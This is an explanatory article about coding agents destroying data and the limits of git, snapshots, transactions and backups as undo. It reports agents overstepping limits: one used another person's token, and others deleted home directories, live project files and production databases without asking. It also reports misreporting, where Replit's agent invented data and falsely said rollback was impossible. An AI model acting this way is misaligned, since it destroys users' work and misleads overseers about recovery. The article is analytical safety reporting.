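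Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 adds two cases from trials among its own staff. In one, the model "took aggressive action in a git repository" and destroyed a user's existing changes. The changes were probably uncommitted, so this case also tests the first premise. In the other, a user asked the agent to open a pull request, but the agent was not logged in to GitHub. It searched an internal system, found an access token that it had identified as somebody else's, and used it. This was a serious breach because nobody had authorised the agent to act under that person's name, even though the action was minor by the standard of reversibility, since anyone can close a pull request in seconds.

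### The 0.8% figure

The incidents show that agents sometimes take steps that are hard to undo, but not how often. The closest available figure is Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. Those calls came from customers' agents on the company's public API, which other software uses to access Claude. They were not a sample of Claude Code sessions, so applying the figure to auto mode is a guess.

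The researchers checked Claude's ratings against internal data where possible, but privacy rules prevented them from inspecting customers' data by hand. Because irreversible calls are so rare, small labelling errors could greatly change the measured rate. If Claude wrongly labelled 1 reversible call in 250 as irreversible, those mistakes would make up half of the reported 0.8%. If it missed half of the truly irreversible calls, the true figure would be higher than reported, unless reversible calls wrongly labelled as irreversible offset the misses.

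The category also includes actions that aren't strictly irreversible. The researchers' example is sending an email to a customer, which a correction can often compensate for. On the other hand, about 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. An agent without email access can't send email, so the rate among less restricted agents could be higher.

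Claude rated each call separately and could consider the conversation up to that point, but not what happened afterwards. Suppose an agent deletes an old backup of a data file while the original is intact, then twenty calls later runs a script that corrupts the original. A rater looking at the deletion would have no reason to mark it as irreversible, even though it removed the only means of recovery.

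Long runs of file edits can greatly lower the share of calls that are irreversible. Suppose one agent makes 400 file edits while 20 others each make two calls, one to look up an order and one to email the customer. Only the 20 emails, or 4.5% of the 440 calls, are irreversible by the researchers' standard, but 20 of the 21 tasks include one.

#### From one call to a whole session

If each call has a probability *p* of being irreversible and the calls are independent, the chance that a session of *n* calls contains at least one is

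1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to the measured rate, and to a rate ten times lower to illustrate what work confined to a repository might look like. Nobody has measured the lower rate.

| Calls in the session | At 0.8% per call | At 0.08% per call |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 33% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 55% | 7.7% |
| 500 | 98% | 33% |

Independence means that one irreversible call doesn't change the likelihood of another. That is false here, because some jobs involve many such calls and others none. If the calls cluster in this way, fewer sessions contain any than if the calls were independent.

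Without the assumption, an average of 0.8 irreversible calls per session, with exactly 100 calls in each session, is consistent with a very wide range of shares of sessions containing an irreversible call. If no session contains more than one, 80% of sessions contain one. If the irreversible calls fill whole sessions, only 0.8% of sessions contain any. The 55% in the table is between these extremes. The true share depends on the mix of work, which the researchers could not reconstruct because they had no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

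Anthropic found that the median stretch of work in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds before the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so the bottom rows of the table describe unusual sessions. But auto mode makes longer stretches practical. Vorwerck quotes a Nuro engineer whose agent worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. A run that long involves more calls and gives a mistake more time to spread before anyone sees it.

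### What people catch at an approval prompt

A person can approve each of an agent's actions instead of letting it act freely. This would reduce the need for undo if people read the prompts carefully, but they probably don't. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe.

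An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

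The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode would have allowed. Neither caught the remaining 110. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The gap is so large that flaws in the study are unlikely to explain all of it. But the testers were working on somebody else's code with nothing of their own at risk, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete her own database. The study also used clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic had earlier tested auto mode on 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions and found that it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.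 The company wrote in that earlier account that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action by hand.

The experiment bears only indirectly on the third premise of the undo argument, because it measured whether people stop a bad command beforehand, not whether they notice the damage afterwards. People may do better reviewing a diff than answering yet another permission prompt after dozens of others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge.

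### Severity in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two ways of working in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. The scale has three published reference points:

- 0 is a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.
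- 7 is production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a production database.
- 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

The scale combines how reversible an action is with how much damage it does and how far the damage reaches. Its example of a 7 is deleting production rows, even though a good backup might restore them. Overwriting a scratch file is harmless mainly because nobody needs the file, which is often untracked, so git may have no copy of it. The scale is reasonable for ranking incidents, but it can't show how much of an action's safety comes from being able to undo it.

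The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for each action. At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level the company tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often its systems flag each kind. Suppose 10 of 10,000 manual sessions and 10 of 10,000 auto mode sessions involve serious harm. If the systems flagged all 20, plus 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto mode sessions, the share with serious harm would be 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, even though the two modes were equally safe.

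Some users also choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when a session involves production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. If many users do this, production-level accidents will be more common in manual sessions even if manual approval is safer. This choice of mode explains the gap less well at low severities, where production work should matter less.

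Anthropic evaluated its own product in all these comparisons, and its models did much of the grading. The outside tests it commissioned covered deliberate attacks, including attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions, so they provide little evidence about ordinary mistakes. The tester experiment is the company's strongest result because auto mode and every tester were presented with the same command, and the outcome did not depend on how severely a model rated the harm.

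## Files deleted outside version control

Users can turn off most of an agent's permission checks, and some do on computers with files that exist nowhere else. In July 2026 several developers reported that Codex, running OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted files they had not asked it to touch. In September another developer wrote that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project, along with the project's git history. Git could not undo these losses, because it can restore only files that someone has added to it and normally stores its history on the same disk as the project.

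### GPT-5.6 Sol and the home directory

The best-documented complaint came from Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he reported running Codex on a cleanup task in Ultra mode, which gives the agent a lot of autonomy. A sub-agent reviewing the work got a path wrong and ran `rm -rf` on his home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents, settings and usually projects. The command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking, and it bypasses the trash. Shumer stopped it after it had deleted most of the files.

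In eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the developer Joey Kudish says the model completed his task correctly and then began a cleanup. Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* reports that Bruno Lemos lost a production database after the model ran "destructive integration tests" unprompted.

OpenAI gave its account on 16 July. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, wrote that the company had investigated "a handful of reports". In his statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the deletions "most commonly" happened when three conditions coincided:

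- The user had enabled full access, with neither the sandbox (which limits what commands can reach) nor auto review (an automatic check on risky actions).
- The model tried to change the variable `HOME` so that it pointed to a temporary directory.
- The model then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

On a Mac or a Linux computer, `HOME` is a setting that contains the path of the user's home directory. Many programs look there for their own settings, so pointing `HOME` at an empty folder is a handy way to test a program without disturbing the real ones. The danger comes when the test is over, as in this invented example:

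```
export HOME=/tmp/test-run    # use a temporary folder as home
./run-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"               # delete the temporary folder
```

If all three lines run in one shell session, the last line deletes the temporary folder. If the last line runs in a new session, `HOME` has its normal value again and the same command deletes the user's actual home folder. Agents often start a new session for each command, so this is a likely explanation, but Sottiaux didn't specify in the statement how the mix-up happened.

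OpenAI confirmed that deletions had occurred and identified the usual cause, but gave no count beyond "a handful". Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux's remark that such incidents happen "extremely rarely", for which he gave no rate. The details of what each developer lost, and exactly what each had asked for, come only from the users' own accounts. Vaughan writes that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode without a sandbox, a stronger claim than Sottiaux's "most commonly". Lemos's loss probably had a different cause, since deleting a home directory would not normally affect a production database.

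OpenAI had seen some of this behaviour before. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* notes that the company's own report on the model describes the model looking for alternatives and taking destructive actions instead of asking. Instructions to be especially persistent made this worse. In one internal test that Vaughan recounts, the model was supposed to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3 but deleted 5, 6 and 7.

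#### The fixes

Sottiaux initially said OpenAI would update the standing instructions it gives the model, guide more users towards safer permission modes, and add safeguards to the program that runs the model's commands. Vaughan reports that a new version of Codex's command-line program, released the same day, recognised more ways of writing a forced `rm`. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* summarises a fuller set of fixes: instructing Codex not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, strengthening the checks on high-risk deletions, and adding safety training against destructive behaviour.

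The instruction about variables is a small change that directly addresses the cause. If the example had used a new variable, `SCRATCH`, it would be empty in a new session, and `rm -rf "$SCRATCH"` would delete nothing. The protection is incomplete, because `rm -rf "$SCRATCH"/*` would then target every folder on the disk. The checks on deletion commands are useful but easier to get around. Vaughan describes them as a list of known patterns that can't cover every form a destructive command might take. For example, a Python script can delete files without using `rm` at all, as reportedly happened with Claude Code two months later.

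### The 48,218 files

The Claude Code case comes from a post on Reddit. The developer, whom the agent called Craig, had given it 11 repair jobs on software that analyses historical stock-options data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that he told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy of the project, called a "mirror", which meant deleting the old one.

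The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look normal but lead to another folder on the same computer. These junctions led to the live project. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, Claude Code wrote a Python script to delete the mirror and included a guard against following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer. The guard did not cover junctions, so the script followed them and deleted what it found in the live project.

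The script ran for 103 seconds and removed 55,550 files, including 48,218 from the live project. The agent noticed and wrote, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

A person approving each command could easily have let this one through, because the script targeted the right folder and visibly took precautions. Counting the files in a dry run would have been a better check. It would have shown 55,550 files in a folder that should have held 7,332, exposing the problem before anything was lost.

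The script also deleted the `objects`, `refs` and `logs` folders inside `.git`, which held the stored versions of the files, the branch names and the reflog. The index, git's list of staged files, survived with 7,221 paths in it. It lists a blob ID for each path, but the blobs were in `objects`. The IDs could help confirm that an old copy from elsewhere was the exact version, but they can't recreate a file. Claude Code's checkpoints couldn't restore the files either, because they leave out deletions by shell commands.

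The post is no longer on Reddit, and TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* uses "allegedly" in its headline. The numbers are consistent with each other and the mechanism is technically plausible, but the story rests on one person's account.

Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) reports that much of the Reddit discussion was about the lack of a remote copy. Pushing to a service such as GitHub would have saved the history, as the commenters said, but it might not have saved most of the files. If the index belonged to the project's only repository, git was tracking at most 7,221 files, or about 15% of the number deleted. Some of the others were git's own objects, and the rest were presumably files that git had never tracked, which a push would not have copied.

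### Why git had nothing to restore

A home directory is not normally a git repository. It contains photographs, browser data, passwords and perhaps a dozen projects, and git has a history only for the projects. In an earlier case, which Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes, Claude ran this command during routine maintenance:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three items are project folders and the last is the user's entire home directory. The developer lost years of project files and family photos. He also lost the Mac's password store, which logged him out of his apps, including Claude Code. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has a reason to publicise such stories, but the command does what the company describes.

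Git can't restore untracked or ignored files inside a project either, because it never stored them. Committed work is safer, but only while the repository survives. By default, git keeps the whole history in the `.git` folder at the top of the project, so an agent that deletes the project folder by mistake also deletes every commit, branch, stash and reflog entry.

File-recovery software can sometimes restore a deleted file, because the file's data may stay on the disk until new data overwrites it. It works less well on modern solid-state drives, because the operating system can use a feature called TRIM to mark areas that no longer hold files, and the drive can then erase them.

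#### Local copies, remotes and snapshots

A file-system snapshot records the state of all or much of a disk at a given moment, whereas a remote holds only what somebody has pushed. The snapshot takes up little space at first because it shares data with the live files. When a program deletes a file, the system keeps the old data for as long as a snapshot uses it. Windows shadow copies, which some commenters suggested to the Claude Code user, are one type of snapshot. The table assumes that the snapshots are on the same disk as the project.

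| Event | Local repository only | Repository pushed to a remote | Local repository with snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent garbles a committed file | Git restores it | Git restores it | Git restores it |
| The agent deletes an untracked or ignored file | No copy | No copy | Back to the last snapshot |
| The agent deletes the project folder | No copy | Back to the last push | Back to the last snapshot |
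| The disk fails | No copy | Back to the last push | No copy |

Suppose the developer with the settings bug pushes her work at 9:00, then commits changes at 11:00 and 14:00 without pushing them. She keeps the passwords for her local setup only in the ignored `.env` file. At 15:40 an agent deletes the project folder. She can recover the 9:00 version from the remote, but not the two later commits or `.env`. Without a remote, she would lose everything. If her computer takes a snapshot every hour, she can restore the whole folder as it was at 15:00, including `.git` and `.env`, and loses 40 minutes of work.

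She would be wise to have both snapshots and a remote. Snapshots expire, and an agent with administrator rights can delete them. A remote usually keeps history for much longer, but it helps only if it is on another disk or machine. Git accepts another folder on the same disk as a remote, and deleting the home directory could delete that folder too.

Developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clean up the temporary files that agents leave behind. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* recounts how the agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete the home directory. The script correctly refused, but the test's cleanup step reused the variable that held the home directory's path, and deleted the directory. Guillemot lost 700 GB of data and a week of work. He got most of the data back from git, the logs of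 his agent sessions, and nix, a tool that rebuilds installed software from a written description. These mostly weren't backups in the usual sense, and he was lucky that so much could be found or rebuilt from them.

### Training agents to leave users' work alone

OpenAI was already training its Codex models to avoid destroying data before the July reports. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead to commands like `rm -rf` and `git reset --hard`. OpenAI had observed that its models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task.

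For example, a developer might rename a function in `settings.py` while an agent is rewriting the same file. The next time the agent reads the file, it finds a change it didn't make, which may break its own code. The agent could easily get the tests passing again by restoring the earlier version, but that would also delete the developer's work.

OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning, which reinforces the behaviour that earns a reward as a model practises tasks. A second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI then built a separate evaluation of whether the trained model preserved users' changes and avoided destructive actions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describe the same method. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the company also added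 instructions to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

The reported scores, which are second-hand, rise from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the score is the share of test cases in which the model left the user's work intact, failures fell from about one in three to about one in eight. That would be a substantial improvement, but the test is designed to provoke the problem and doesn't measure how often the agent destroys work in ordinary use, where conflicting edits are presumably less common.

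It also would not predict the July deletions. The training teaches a model to keep edits it can see belong to the user, but in the `HOME` incidents the agent was trying to remove its own temporary folder and had the wrong path. A model that kept every conflicting edit could still make that mistake.

#### Results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI simulated its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol and graded the model's misbehaviour by severity. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and OpenAI lists some deletions of data as one example. Vaughan reports level 3 rates of 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and treats them as rates of destructive actions, but the category is broader than that.

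Vaughan also argues that someone who triggers thousands of agent actions a day will almost inevitably see a destructive one within a working week. This depends on whether the percentage is a rate per action or per task. If it is per action and the actions are independent, 10,000 actions in a week give an 85% chance of at least one serious misstep. If it is per task, a developer who gives the agent 100 tasks in a week has about a 2% chance.

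GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems to do better than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. It also reports that Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as causing data loss, in realistic browsing and office settings.

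None of these results continues the series from 0.66 to 0.88, because the older evaluation scores how a model handles a particular conflict, while the simulations test for many kinds of misbehaviour in a broad mix of work. A model could improve on one and get worse on the other. Even the results for Sol and Astra are hard to combine. If the two simulations did measure the same thing, half of Sol's rate would still be about three times the rate for GPT-5.5, so "half as many as Sol" is less reassuring than it sounds.

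### Conduct and isolation where no copy exists

If no copy of a file exists outside the agent's reach, the file's safety depends on whether the agent issues a destructive command and whether the computer carries it out.

It is hard to guarantee that an agent will delete files safely, because deletion is often part of its job. Shumer's agent, Guillemot's agent and the agent that rebuilt the mirror all had a legitimate reason to delete something, and each deleted the wrong thing. Training an agent never to delete would make it useless for this work, so it has to get the target right every time, including when a variable has changed or a folder turns out to be a junction.

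Isolation can limit the damage when an agent tries to delete the wrong files. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the default settings let Codex's commands write only inside the project and make the `.git` folder read-only. A command that tried to delete the rest of the home directory would fail, and one that deleted the project's files would leave the committed history in place. These settings make committing less convenient, because it writes to `.git` and so needs extra permission.

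The settings protect committed work much better than the rest of the project. An agent in the sandbox can still permanently delete an untracked file, and automatic review may not prevent this. Vaughan cites a report from April 2026 in which an agent decided that its rewrite of a program from Python to Go was "complete enough" and issued a command to delete the user's project, which the automatic reviewer approved. The developer is relying on the agent's judgement to preserve uncommitted files in the workspace unless she copies them somewhere else before the agent starts.

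## Database migrations and deleted backups

A live database changes with every customer's order, so a backup starts to go out of date at once, and restoring it can remove good data along with the damage. Anthropic has published little about the production migrations its agents attempted, but two public cases are better documented: the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database on Replit in July 2025 and a similar loss at the start-up PocketOS in April 2026. In both cases, people believed for a while that the data was permanently lost, but they got it back.

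### Why reverting a migration doesn't bring back the data

Developers usually keep migrations, the scripts that change a database, in the repository. A migration tool runs the scripts in order and records in the database which ones have run. Many migrations come with a reverse migration, a second script that is supposed to undo the first.

Suppose an online shop has a table of 10,000 orders, each with a delivery slot that the customer chose. A developer asks an agent to simplify the checkout page. The agent removes the question about delivery slots, then writes a migration and runs it on the live database:

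```
forward:  ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN delivery_slot;
reverse:  ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN delivery_slot text;
```

If the developer reverts the agent's commit, git brings back the old checkout page and removes the migration script from the working files, but it doesn't change the database. The shop may now be worse off, because the old page tries to save each slot in a column that no longer exists, and orders fail. The database company Neon (2025) says of apps in general that restoring the code alone won't bring back a working app after a change to the data or its structure.

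The reverse migration recreates the column, which gets the checkout page working again, but the column is empty for all 10,000 orders. The customers' choices were never in the repository, and no script could work them out from the remaining data. If the shop offers six slots, there are 6¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of choices, and dropping the column leaves the same table for every one of them.

A migration has an exact inverse only if different starting states always lead to different results. Renaming a column meets this condition, and so does adding an empty column, at least until customers start to fill it. Dropping a column that holds data does not, nor does rounding every price to a whole euro.

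Recovering the values requires a copy of the data. Suppose the shop's nightly backup ran at 02:00, when the table had 9,700 orders. The migration ran at 14:00, when it had 10,000. At 17:00, when it had 10,120, a driver asked why his schedule was blank.

| Repair | Orders in the table | Orders with a delivery slot |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reverse migration | 10,120 | 0 |
| Replace the live database with the 02:00 backup | 9,700 | 9,700 |
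| Load the 02:00 backup separately and copy the slots across | 10,120 | 9,700 |
| Rebuild the database as of 13:59 separately and copy the slots across | 10,120 | 10,000 |

The simplest way to use a backup is to replace the live database with it, but this deletes 420 orders. It also reverses every change made to older orders since 02:00, so an order cancelled after that time becomes active again. Customers' payments would still stand, so the shop would have taken money for orders it has no record of.

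Copying only the lost column is slower but much better. It still leaves 120 orders without a slot, because nobody asked those customers for one. The shop can compensate by writing to them, but it can't restore answers they never gave.

### Transactions and the moment of commit

Databases have an undo of their own, the transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A transaction ends with `COMMIT`, which makes the changes permanent, or `ROLLBACK`, which discards them. (A database commit has nothing to do with a git commit.) In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the developer could have tried out the agent's change like this:

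```
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN delivery_slot;
SELECT * FROM orders LIMIT 10;    -- inspect the result
ROLLBACK;                         -- the column and its values are back
```

Until the commit, other users of the database can't see the change, so rolling back returns the database to its earlier state. After the commit, `ROLLBACK` no longer undoes the change. Other programs can read the new data and act on it, and the developer needs a backup to recover the old data.

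When a developer tests a migration inside a transaction on a live system, PostgreSQL locks the table until the transaction ends, so customers' orders wait while the developer checks the result. Most command-line clients commit each statement immediately unless the user has explicitly opened a transaction, so an agent that runs a single `ALTER TABLE` without opening one cannot roll it back.

Some databases cannot roll back structural changes. PostgreSQL, SQLite and Microsoft's SQL Server can undo most of them, although PostgreSQL cannot delete a whole database inside a transaction. MySQL and Oracle automatically commit statements such as `ALTER TABLE` and `DROP TABLE`, along with any earlier changes in the same transaction. If a migration of three structural steps fails at the third, PostgreSQL can return to the starting point, but MySQL keeps the first two steps and somebody has to clean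 up by hand. An agent used to trying changes in a transaction and rolling them back could therefore cause permanent damage on MySQL or Oracle.

Transactions protect well against a migration that crashes halfway, but they do little against a mistaken migration that runs without errors, because an agent that has misread the request will commit it.

### Adding the new structure before removing the old

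Developers can arrange a migration so that the destructive step comes last and alone. Suppose the shop wants to replace the text in `delivery_slot` ("Tuesday morning") with an exact start time in a new column, `delivery_start`. The careful sequence is:

1. Add `delivery_start`, empty, and leave `delivery_slot` alone.
2. Change the program so that it writes every new order to both columns.
3. Fill in `delivery_start` for the old orders.
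4. Change the program so that it reads from `delivery_start`.
5. After a few weeks without trouble, stop writing to `delivery_slot`, and later drop it.

Through step 4, the developer can undo everything by reverting code, because the old column still has a correct value for every order. Once the program stops writing to the old column, its data becomes outdated, and after the column is dropped, only a backup can restore it. The method requires several releases and some duplicate data, but it makes most of the work about as reversible as an ordinary code change. This suits a team that wants to give an agent the first four steps and keep the last for a person.

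A tool may process a direct column rename as a deletion followed by an addition. If it only compares the old database structure with the new one, it can't distinguish between renaming `delivery_slot` to `delivery_start` and deleting the first column and adding the second. Replit's documentation warns that users who publish an app with a renamed column must confirm the rename or lose the data in the column.

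### Point-in-time recovery

The best repair in the shop's table needed the database as it stood at 13:59, twelve hours after the last backup. Point-in-time recovery makes this possible. PostgreSQL writes every change to a log before it changes the tables. With a full backup and an unbroken series of these logs, it can load the 02:00 backup, repeat the logged changes in order and stop just before the migration. This also restores the 300 orders from that morning, because they are in the log.

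Railway, a hosting company, offers both kinds of protection for PostgreSQL. Its ordinary backups restore a database to the times when they were taken. When a customer turns on point-in-time recovery, Railway also archives the log in a separate storage area, and the customer can restore the database to any moment the archive covers.

Whoever restores the database has to know when the damage happened. If they choose a recovery time even a second too late, replaying the log will repeat the migration as well. If an agent's script has been saving the wrong tax rate for three days, going back far enough to remove the errors also removes three days of orders.

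Restoring a backup can itself destroy data. In an ordinary restore, Railway puts the old data on a new volume (a virtual disk), waits for the customer to approve the switch and keeps the previous volume. But it also removes any backups newer than the one the customer picked, so someone who guesses under pressure and picks last week's backup could lose last night's.

### The Replit case

Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an app for the community of entrepreneurs run online by his company, SaaStr. He had no developer on the project. According to SaaStr, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything, and had repeated it to the agent in eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text that the agent read, and nothing in the software enforced it. Lemkin also had not realised that Replit gave each app a single database for both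 testing and live use.

On the ninth day the agent got empty results from a query and ran `npm run db:push` without asking, according to screenshots described in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). Each project defines what this command does, but it usually changes a database to match the structure described in the code, dropping whatever doesn't match. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) calls it a wrapper around the commands that drop and create tables. Such tools usually change the database directly, without writing a migration script, so a reviewer might find nothing in the diff.

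The agent's message listed the losses as records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The command and the counts come from the agent's statements, which are weak evidence because Lemkin had already caught it inventing data and test reports. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database.

#### The false statement about rollback

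The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin posted after trying it, as quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

Replit had launched this feature two months earlier. In May 2025, Neon, which hosted the databases, described how each checkpoint in Replit's new history view covered data as well as code. The Stack (2025) found that Replit also told users in its quick-start guide that a rollback included database changes. Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. This explanation is more useful than Lemkin's charge that the agent lied, because a language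 model with no information about a feature can still produce a fluent answer about it.

The agent was wrong that the records could not be recovered, but believing it could have cost Lemkin the chance to restore them. Neon says it typically kept a database's history for up to seven days, so the old records might have expired if he had spent the next week rebuilding them by hand. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the claim instead of relying on it.

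Reports disagree about whether the data was recovered. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, calls the loss permanent. Fortune writes that Lemkin recovered the data manually, and SFist (2025) writes that Replit confirmed the data was restored from backup. Those two accounts are compatible if Lemkin started the rollback himself and it used history that Replit had stored. The OECD entry is almost certainly wrong, since it conflicts with Lemkin's own posts.

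The harm was small for the deletion of a company database. Tianzhou estimates the loss at about 100 hours, with no lost revenue because the app was not yet in commercial use. The 100 hours may be too high, since SaaStr gives roughly the same figure for all the time Lemkin had spent building the app, and the rollback saved much of that work.

#### What Replit changed

Within days Masad announced that Replit would automatically give each app separate databases for development and production. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything, and Replit made the agent search the company's documentation. SaaStr welcomed most of this but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Tianzhou, whose company sells database access controls, writes that a rule in a prompt is "a request, not a lock". He has a commercial interest in that view,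 but the case supports it. If the agent's database account had been read-only, `db:push` would have failed however the agent interpreted its instructions.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. The agent can still delete a column from the development database, and Replit applies that deletion to production when the user publishes the app. Before that happens, the user sees a warning about changes that could remove data, can test the app on a migrated copy of production, and has to approve the changes. This is a large improvement, but it relies on the user to judge the changes, and Lemkin had chosen Replit so that he could build software without a developer.

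Rollback has also become more complicated. By default, a Replit rollback now leaves the database unchanged. The user has to tick a box to include the development database, and has to restore the production database through a separate procedure. The default is sensible, because an automatic restore would delete recent customer data whenever someone undid a change to a web page. But a user who remembers Lemkin's story and clicks "Rollback" in an emergency will get back only the code.

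### The PocketOS case

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The steps below follow his account.

1. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the service. It ran into a credential mismatch.
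2. The agent decided, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database.
3. It needed an API token, a password that programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.
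5. The backups that Railway stored with the volume went too. The newest copy PocketOS could still use was three months old.

When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession. A model's later explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it acted, but the deletion request itself is consistent with a mix-up between staging and production.

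The same message quoted a safety rule that the agent had supposedly broken. The rule forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands", such as a force push or a hard reset, unless the user asks for them. It doesn't cover deleting a volume, which is not a git command. Whoever wrote the rule had the repository in mind, but the agent did far more damage outside the repository than any git command in the project could have done.

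#### The weekend without an answer

Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes "a 30-hour outage", but in Crane's account 30 hours is how long he had waited for an answer. By the time he wrote, PocketOS had loaded the three-month-old copy, and its customers could use the software again, with large gaps in their data.

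On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment histories, which don't necessarily show which car a customer reserved. The newest rental businesses were entirely missing from PocketOS's database, though Stripe was still billing them, and Crane expected that problem to take weeks to fix.

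On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data was restored "apparently in full".

#### Railway's account

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account from a few days after the deletion, Abdelwahab writes that the customer was back up "with all their data". He explains that volumes deleted through Railway's web dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the agent used an older API route, where deletion took effect immediately and could not be undone. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

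His account and Crane's conflict on three points, and most of the conflict goes away on a closer look.

Crane wrote that the backups were deleted with the volume, citing a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups *look* unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any. He doesn't state which copy Railway used. Crane accurately described what a customer could see and access, but Railway had at least one more copy that he didn't know about.

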